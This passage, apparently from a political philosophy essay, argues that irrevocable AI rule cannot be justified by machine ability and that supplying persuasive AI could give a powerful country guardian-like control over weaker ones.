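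AI rule, meaning authority that people cannot withdraw, is harder to justify than delegation. A revocable arrangement would also save the 200 extra lives a year, so making it irrevocable only prevents people from ending it. A defender could reply that they might end it foolishly, perhaps in a panic after one scandal, but a waiting period or a second vote would reduce that risk. To justify removing the choice altogether, the defender would have to show that people cannot be trusted to decide who makes decisions for them. That is again a claim that people lack competence, which does not follow from the machine's ability.

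A country with advanced AI might cite it to revive the comparison with children and claim a right to govern a country that lacks it. But the superior ability would belong to the machines, and buying them would not make the first country's citizens any more mature. The second country's citizens could use the same machines if they had access, so the gap would be a reason to share the technology rather than to rule. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI may increase the influence of whoever has the best systems or, if everyone has equal access, of whoever supplies them. A powerful country might therefore gain much of a guardian's control over a weaker one by supplying its AI, without annexing it or claiming that its people were like children.
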